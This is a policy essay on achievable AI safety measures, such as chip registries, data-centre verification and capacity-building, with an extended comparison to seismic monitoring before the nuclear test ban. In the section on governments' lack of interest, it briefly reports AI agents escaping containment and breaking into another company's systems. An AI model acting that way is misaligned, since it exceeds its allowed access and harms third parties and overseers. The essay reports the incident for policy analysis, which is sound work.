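# AI safety policy goals achievable now: coordination among leading developers and infrastructure built before superintelligence

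## The goals, the actors and the time available

AI safety policy consists of the laws, agreements and company practices that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some proposed measures are drastic, such as a treaty to halt the development of more capable systems. Others are modest, such as a hotline for two governments to report AI accidents to each other, or a record of who owns the most powerful chips. Governments and companies could begin the modest measures with the powers and budgets they have in December 2026. Advocates want these measures partly for their immediate uses and partly because a drastic measure, if one became necessary, would depend on them.

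### The technology in brief

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train it using software that processes enormous quantities of text, code and practice problems and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing capacity, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The same chips can do either job, so a data centre that serves customers one week can train a successor model the next.

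Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify these "open-weight" models. A developer that later finds a problem can withdraw a model whose weights are secret, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Superintelligence means AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. No system meets that standard yet, though models have surpassed the experts in parts of mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, in its statements to mean AI in general, so a "super intelligence"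 agreement may cover only systems like the chatbots of 2026.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. People use the phrase for two situations. In the first, AI systems drive each new generation on their own. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that this "is not happening today". In the second, human researchers work faster because AI writes their code and runs their experiments, which is already routine at the leading companies.

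### Who can act

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Agreement is easier among so few companies, but because their models are so close in capability, a company that slowed down alone could expect a rival to overtake it soon. The order also shifts quickly, so any club of leading developers needs a way to admit newcomers. Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a large proprietary model when Argon scored 53 on another index, where its predecessor had scored 30 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

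Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the strongest open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model performs as well on cybersecurity tests as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. So in cybersecurity at least, if only the US companies adopt a safeguard, similarly capable models without it are free to download about half a year later.

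The United States and China can each regulate their own companies but not the other's. In the United States, Congress can legislate, several states already have, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI.

Testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate frontier models. The oldest, the UK AI Security Institute, has tested them since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Private evaluators do similar work. The best known, METR, has run trial risk assessments with all three leading developers as well as Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office,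 which supervises developers under the EU's AI law. The United Nations and other international bodies can convene governments and commission scientific assessments, but they cannot give developers orders.

### What makes a goal achievable now

A policy goal is realistic for this year if it meets four conditions: people can support it without agreeing that a catastrophe is near, its cost is modest, some actor has the power to carry it out, and it stays useful under several futures, including one in which AI progress stalls.

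These conditions exclude many proposals. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the wish list that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave in his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise inside government all meet the conditions. A government could use a chip record to catch smugglers, for example, even if it never signed an AI treaty. The list also includes a rule that fails the conditions, which would make companies use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and development. Congress could pass such a law, but it would restrict the companies' main activity, and few people would vote for it unless they already feared rapid progress.

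Equipment for checking data centres is only partly achievable now. A company or a government laboratory can already develop and test a prototype, but installing it in both American and Chinese data centres would take an agreement that nobody has negotiated. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is small compared with the nearly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). However, the cost estimate comes from people who want the equipment built.

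The policy goals that are achievable can change within a year. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills on AI safety, including some it had earlier declined to support. Lehane said the reason was the recent jump in capabilities. He also committed the company to work with its rivals on safety standards "with or without government support", and to seek binding federal rules. OpenAI has its own interests in those rules, which it wants to apply only to the few best-resourced laboratories and not to entrench incumbents. It would be both one of those laboratories and an incumbent.

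The goals are of two kinds, coordination and infrastructure. Coordination means that actors agree on how to behave. For example, companies might promise to monitor their models for unauthorised behaviour, or two governments might promise to warn each other of accidents. Infrastructure means the institutions, legal powers, records, tested equipment and other things that some agreements need before they can work. The term here does not include data centres. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, each would want to know how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. Without a way to find out, the two governments would have to rely on trust, and they have little trust in each other.

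The families also differ in lead time, the time between deciding to build something and having it work. Leaders can announce a promise at the end of a summit, but an inspectorate needs staff and legal authority, and a tamper-resistant device needs testing by engineers who try to break it. Having such things ready lets a later government choose a policy that would otherwise be closed to it, and the value of this is called optionality. The case for investing in optionality early, as the legal researchers Winter and Bullock present it, rests on five assumptions and depends partly on how much time remains.

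### How fast AI is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest outside look at the current pace. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. It concluded that the company was improving its models on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on it have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

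The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is also tentative, though METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

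Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up competitors. Partway through the review, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR was there by invitation and acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have this weakness. METR still contradicted Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

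Google, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. Some components were automated, but humans were still involved. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, yet around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, The News International reported.

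Both statements can be true. The October finding concerns the whole path from research idea to finished model, while Kavukcuoglu probably meant the phrase in the looser sense, that AI helps scientists design and debug its successors. Code can become much faster to write while the path as a whole barely shortens, if people still spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. The usage figures that Patel collected from the other two companies call for the same caution, because they show how much researchers rely on AI, not how much sooner the next model arrives. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

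### What the forecasts measure

Most of the disagreement about dates is about a feedback loop in which better AI finds better training methods, which make better AI, even if the stock of chips stays the same. Some economic models imply that this loop could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Experts were already divided in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the question. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

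Patel's argument for a strong loop is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models already excel. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and an experiment can settle that without a deep theory of why. The best reply concerns how the goal is chosen. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, separates research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His example, reported by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), is the decision to pursue intelligence by predicting text when others were teaching machines to play games. He credits that decision to human intuition, and no one yet knows whether AI can make such a leap.

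*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation in which Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued over the loop. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published on 16 November, is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who also sits on OpenAI's board. Patel's own estimate comes from his essay on mathematics and AI research, published on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

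| Forecaster | Given in | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median: end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
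| Erdil | November 2026 | "Full automation", not further defined | Median: 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 |

Kokotajlo's dates are for the automation of AI research alone, and superintelligence would come some time later. Patel's milestone covers every field, including those where nobody can check an answer quickly. If the feedback loop is weak, AI research could be fully automated in 2028 and Erdil could still be right about 2040, as long as his "full automation" means all work and not just research. If the loop is strong, AI would match experts in every field soon after research is automated, as Patel expects, and Erdil's 2040 estimate would be far too late. The estimates also change. Kokotajlo gave his July median before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and by late November he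 had moved to an earlier date.

The range of forecasts matters more than any single date when choosing what to build. On Kokotajlo's view, little will be working in time unless someone has already begun it. That might include commitments between companies, a staffed channel between governments and perhaps a first count of chips. Erdil's median forecast would leave more than a decade, enough time to design verification equipment, let rivals try to break it and install it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but according to Patel, he and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan under either man's estimate of the odds, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may one day be necessary.

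## The argument for building capacity before it is needed

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know whether they will have to. Under their plan, governments would avoid restrictive rules for now but quickly acquire the staff, information and legal powers to regulate competently if the need became clear. The plan is "radical" mainly because it accepts very large public spending, which Winter and Bullock justify on the grounds that AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

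### The market and the precautionary principle

Some libertarians would leave AI mostly to the market. Adam Thierer, for example, wants governments to enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise let companies innovate without asking permission. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this, since they think overregulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But in their view the libertarian position usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and a government that discovers comparable military uses for AI will intervene whatever its philosophy. If it has no expertise by then, it may regulate harshly or badly, which would hurt the companies too.

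The precautionary principle, in its strict form, forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its backers prove it safe. It would justify a ban on AI research, or a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Winter and Bullock object that such rules can do more harm than the risks they address. They take more seriously the argument that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit, but they doubt that it supports a ban. Research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, they write, and advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a ban limited to democracies, but it has much less force against a treaty that China had also signed and that each side could check.

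### The assumptions

The essay lists four assumptions, as does LawAI's announcement of it, *Radical Optionality* (2026). An earlier preview by Winter and Bullock listed five, and the extra one is the second below.

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years. "Transformative" means that it sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
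2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
3. People are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do and how best to govern it.
4. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so it will need some government oversight.
5. Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so society cannot wait until it exists.

The ten-year possibility is the easiest to accept. Winter and Bullock do not defend it, but people who disagree about much else accept something like it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) rejects the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, but still calls advanced AI a transformative technology. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extended the period to 15 years and asked readers to accept only a small chance.

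The argument does not need the assumption about benefits, since someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want competent regulators. The assumption supports the other half of the plan, to be lenient with companies in the meantime. Winter and Bullock keep a weaker form of it in the final essay, where they say that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run, though they admit this is a rough heuristic.

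It is hard to dispute that governments don't know which AI rules they will need. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. But uncertainty alone is a reason to wait. By watching for another year, a government can learn more about which rules it needs and avoid paying for things it would never use.

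Winter and Bullock call government oversight inevitable, but a fair chance of it would be enough for their argument. Their example suggests that governments intervene whether or not they have prepared. They say the US Department of War appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But even if oversight is certain, a government that could set it up quickly would not need to start early.

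The conclusion therefore depends on lead times. If a government could create an expert agency in a month, it would do best to wait even if every other assumption held, because it would know more by then and lose only the month. If the agency takes three years to create, a government that waits may not have one when it needs it. Winter and Bullock give several reasons to expect lead times of years. Private companies can pay specialists orders of magnitude more than governments do, secure testing takes time to establish, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. However, they do not estimate how long each of their own measures would take, and the times surely vary. Companies could send reports to an existing agency soon after a rule required it, whereas a new testing laboratory would first have to hire people who can run the tests.

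### When waiting fails

A government that waits for clear warning before it starts building a tool will finish it too late if building takes longer than the time between the warning and the moment the tool must work.

Governments may have little time to act after they recognise a danger, because institutions often recognise fast trends late. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. Governments also use up some of the remaining time deciding what to do.

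Early building pays when

p × q × D > C

where p is the chance that the tool will be necessary, q is the chance that L exceeds W, D is the loss that having the tool would avoid, and C is the cost of building it early. Winter and Bullock leave out q when they write that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost of a measure "a thousand times over". If a government could build a tool just as well after the warning, q is close to zero, and even enormous stakes do not justify starting early. The formula also assumes that the early start itself finishes in time.

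Suppose engineers need 12 to 24 months to build and test equipment that shows what the chips in a data centre are doing, and it must work by the end of 2028. If they begin in December 2026, they will finish between December 2027 and December 2028, which is in time even on the slowest schedule, though with only weeks to spare. If they begin in January 2028, they will finish between January 2029 and January 2030, missing the deadline by anywhere from a few days to more than a year.

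Suppose the early start costs $5 billion, in line with the estimate from Kokotajlo's group, and p is 10%. With 12 months' warning, q is close to 1, so starting early pays if it avoids a loss of more than $50 billion. With 18 months' warning, and every build time from 12 to 24 months equally likely, q is one half and the threshold doubles to $100 billion. D must also account for the chance that the equipment fails or that rival governments never agree to install it. If there is only a 10% chance that it works and governments use it, the harm at stake in the 12-month case must exceed $500 billion for starting early to pay.

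Now suppose the need comes at the end of 2040. The case for starting this year is then weaker. Both start dates leave more than a decade to spare, engineers who began as late as the end of 2038 would still finish in time, and equipment built for the chips of 2026 would probably be obsolete by the time it was needed. But it would still be unsafe to wait for conclusive evidence. If clear warning still came only 12 months ahead, a government that waited for it would begin at the end of 2039 and finish up to a year late, just as in the 2028 case.

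Nobody knows which date applies, and a forecaster can take both seriously. Erdil's median is 2040, but he also gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, according to Patel. The calculation uses 10%, half of Erdil's figure, based on a guess that only half of such explosions would create a need for this equipment.

The build time of 12 to 24 months is also a guess, and it may be too hopeful. According to the Oxford Martin School report *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments could check compliance with rules on data-centre AI "within a few years if serious efforts are made". If that means three years, even a start in December 2026 would miss the end of 2028 by about a year. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that operators could add to existing data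 centres, because new AI hardware takes years to develop. An online draft of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets a deployment target of weeks or months. Nobody has yet met this design requirement, and engineers would first have to attack the system and learn what causes its false alarms.

Rules can be put in place sooner than equipment can be developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a rule against housing AI chips alongside other computers as highly feasible within one to two years. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers already developing the equipment.

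### What Winter and Bullock recommend

A government can narrow the gap between L and W without building a whole tool in advance. It can lengthen W by learning of danger sooner, or shorten L by doing the slow parts ahead of time. Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations do one or the other.

| Recommendation | What it would involve | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and reporting | Companies publish their safety policies and send sensitive details to a federal agency; auditors later check both | Earlier warning |
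| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers to the government even if no one has broken a law | Earlier warning |
| Model evaluations | Congress gives CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money; governments subsidise private evaluators | Earlier warning, experienced staff |
| Information sharing | Agencies and allied governments set up secure channels; antitrust guidance lets companies exchange safety information | Earlier warning, faster response |
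| Flexible rules | Agencies define "frontier model" and update the definition; some rules apply only after a stated trigger | Shorter lead time |
| Hiring | Governments pay more, recruit faster and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies | Shorter lead time |
| Security of model weights | Government sets voluntary standards and can make them a condition of federal contracts | Prevents theft that would make later controls useless |
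| Caution about overriding state laws | Congress overrides state AI laws only once it has settled on a federal approach | Keeps existing rules in force |

Some of these measures would take very little money or effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Audits would cost companies more, though still little in their view. Taxpayers would bear most of the expense. Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital, which goes further than their argument allows. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes a milder version, an "extraordinary amount". But Congress has little time for AI bills and few experts want government jobs, so effort spent on one measure usually leaves less for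 others, and the formula can help to rank them.

Winter and Bullock's list includes neither a chip registry nor equipment for checking data centres. They think a treaty to prohibit frontier AI development is a bad idea, so they have less reason to prepare for one. Their argument about lead times still applies to that equipment, arguably more strongly, because hardware is harder to improvise than a reporting form.

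### When governments are not interested

Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* in November 2025, when few governments were eager to spend heavily on AI safety. Britain had hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but at its successor in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

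Whittlestone suggests three paths for people who work on safety policy. First, they can try to raise political interest, either by persuading officials directly or through public concern. Second, they can accept the current level of interest and propose measures that also serve other goals. A government that wants economic growth might fund AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against engineered pathogens. A government worried about national security might prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks on power or water systems. Whittlestone insists that the other goal must be genuine. Third, they can draft policies that have no chance today, so that the drafts are ready if an accident or a startling new capability increases political support.

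Accidents of roughly that kind happened the following summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, a member of Congress gave the keynote at a policy event on the failures. By late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026).

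Governments moved more slowly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter that draws on *New York Times* reporting, described their response in late September as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. A ready draft would have saved some of that time, but it could not have supplied trained inspectors or tested equipment. The third path therefore works better for laws than for equipment.

### Fixing the wrong design

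Early rules can lock in a mistake, an objection Winter and Bullock themselves raise against regulators who try to predict a technology and legislate for it in advance. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. The EU's AI law has a similar problem. Some of its duties attach to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own duties.

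Winter and Bullock propose building expertise first and letting agencies, which can act faster than legislatures, update the definitions. But voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, especially if the agency can skip public consultation, and small companies lose the reassurance of a fixed threshold. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to SB 1047 to provide that reassurance, but they consider some loss of certainty acceptable for a technology so important to national security, as long as Congress limits what it delegates.

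Delegation does not help if the whole idea is mistaken. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), Muehlhauser warned that further analysis might easily change his mind about his own list. Equipment carries the same risk. Cankaya proposes recording broad evidence of what the chips did and leaving the analysis to software, so that a new rule would not need new hardware. This helps less if the chips themselves change. Starting with a prototype is therefore safer, because it reveals most design errors at a small fraction of the cost of a full installation.

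### Abuse of new powers

A government that acquires the means to regulate may use them too soon, or against its opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that measures such as reporting, evaluation and better hiring are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". They leave out broader emergency powers for the same reason, although a sudden catastrophe might call for them. They also suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and that governments should develop tests of whether systems do so.

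Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but not with this reassurance. He notes that a motivated government can often stretch a power well beyond what its drafters intended. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War supports his point, since by their own account the government turned powers meant for enemies against a domestic company. Bullock concedes that he cannot promise new powers will never be abused.

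Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House to prevent abuse, which offers little protection if the White House is the abuser. One reader of Bullock's article cited a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that, by the reader's account, lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader doubted that an agency in that position could keep the expert staff the strategy needs. Some measures are also easier to abuse than others. A laboratory that tests models gives a president little to misuse, but a list of every large AI data centre would help a government that wanted to seize them.

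Private bodies could hold some of these powers, and Winter and Bullock expect them to be more flexible than agencies, but a group of companies cannot legally force a member to follow its standards. Even the best-known proposals for private regulators, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Clark, include a government office to supervise them.

### Racing ahead, or settling for too little

Preparing to stop AI development might speed it up, because leaders who believe they can stop it at short notice may let it run faster until then. The worry is most serious for equipment that has been designed but not built, or never tested against determined cheating, because leaders could count on it and then be unable to stop. But companies are already racing without such equipment, so preparation has little restraint to undermine. Governments could reduce the danger further by stating in advance what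 would trigger a slowdown, so that being able to stop does not become a reason to delay doing so.

Building verification equipment early could also make it easier to pause AI training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working equipment, the data centres could come back on and serve customers while each side checked that nobody was training new models. A pause would then cost much less and, in David's view, would be more likely to happen. David is not an expert and used AI heavily in writing the post, but the technical details do not affect the economic point that governments are more likely to sign an agreement that leaves existing AI services running.

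Some people want AI development to stop now and fear that modest measures will replace a halt. A politician who has passed a reporting law can claim to have dealt with AI, and a company that has published vague conditions for pausing can carry on as before. Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so its supporters should back preparation while they campaign for more. Their argument is persuasive for measures that a halt would need anyway, such as records of where the chips are, but less so for disclosure laws, which could use up the public's concern without bringing a halt closer. The claim that a treaty is unrealistic is also weaker than when their essay appeared in April, because OpenAI's chief scientist is now discussing how to coordinate a slowdown.

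### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues would put the effort into resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what anyone can achieve by controlling a few developers.

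Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, they argue, the most drastic tools may not be necessary for many years, and governments will have more warning. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, partly to get early signs of recursive self-improvement. Such tests would also lengthen the warning time.

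However, resilience also takes time to build. An electricity company cannot replace vulnerable control systems in the week after an attack, and a hospital has to practise working without its software before the software fails. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. On that evidence, the resilience objection changes which tools to build first, but it does not justify waiting for a crisis to build them. A government could test its power grid's backup systems and pay for a prototype of the data-centre equipment in the same year.

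## Seismic monitoring before the nuclear test ban

If building infrastructure early helps, past agreements should have been easier to reach when experts had already done the technical work. The nuclear test ban is a good case for checking this. Governments negotiated over a ban around 1960 with almost no data, and again in the 1990s, after scientists from both sides of the Cold War had spent nearly two decades designing a way to monitor it.

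### Why the 1963 ban left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958, largely because radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Their experts agreed that they could detect explosions in the air or the sea from sound waves, radio waves and debris. But a test deep underground releases no debris and can be detected from far away only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), about ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves similar in size to Rainier's.

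The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. Background noise easily hides the first movement of a weak signal, so the method needs many good stations. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

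A few months later, the American delegation reported that new tests in Nevada had made the problem look much harder. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the true number was about zero. Part of the error came from converting seismic magnitude into yield. Romney apparently used the formula

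m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where old, stable rock transmits the waves more efficiently. In 1960 the United States offered to ban only those underground tests above magnitude 4.75. It thought this would let the Soviet Union test up to about 19 kilotons, when the real limit in Kazakhstan would have been 2.5.

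Early in 1959, while the experts were still debating the Nevada results, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb exploded inside a large enough cavern might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

The negotiators argued over inspections because they had so little confidence in the instruments. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which feared that inspectors would spy, offered three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more willing to compromise, and in 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. President Kennedy lowered his demand to 8 to 10 inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only 2 or 3. Congress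 also seemed unlikely to approve a full ban on any terms he would accept. That summer the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that seismology reached the standard the United States had wanted by the late 1960s, and that the network planned in 1958 would have exceeded it about tenfold. Better seismology in 1963 might have produced a full ban, although testing continued for another quarter of a century after the instruments were good enough in 1970. Limited detection was only one obstacle, since some officials and weapons scientists wanted to keep testing regardless of what seismologists could detect.

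### The Group of Scientific Experts

The failure did at least bring in money for research. By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on a seismic programme that included 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there. Rival governments still had no monitoring system they could share. After an expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce one. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments, as Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story*.

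The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Experts and officials from 27 countries attended at least one of its first four sessions. They came from NATO countries including the United States, Britain and West Germany, from Warsaw Pact countries including the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, and from countries in neither alliance, such as Sweden, India and Egypt. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact member at the first session, but the others soon followed, and China had joined by 1986. The group was asked only to specify a network of stations, the means of sending data and the centres that would analyse it. Governments kept the decision on whether to ban tests, which probably made it easier for the scientists to cooperate.

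At first the group had a possible treaty to work for, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a full ban in the late 1970s. Those talks came to nothing, and the scientists carried on for more than a decade without any. Their first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would send brief measurements of every signal it detected and supply full recordings only on request. The group then tried out its ideas in three large tests, mainly on natural earthquakes. Ringdal and colleagues give these figures:

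| Test | Dates | Participants | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic readings only; data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Full recordings as well; a fourth centre in Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries by the end | The whole system, with a single centre in Arlington |

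The group learned from the first test that it needed better equipment and common standards, and from the second that it should have one data centre instead of four. The third test was close to a working service. The centre in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. Signing up other countries still took "much more time than expected", NORSAR (1996) reported while the test was under way.

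Progress was slow for the first ten years, partly because the Soviet Union and its allies preferred small steps. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed a much fuller exchange of digital recordings. Soviet experts began to attend workshops outside Geneva, and in 1987 several toured the Norwegian arrays. An array is a cluster of seismometers whose signals a computer adds together, so waves from one direction reinforce each other while random noise tends to cancel out.

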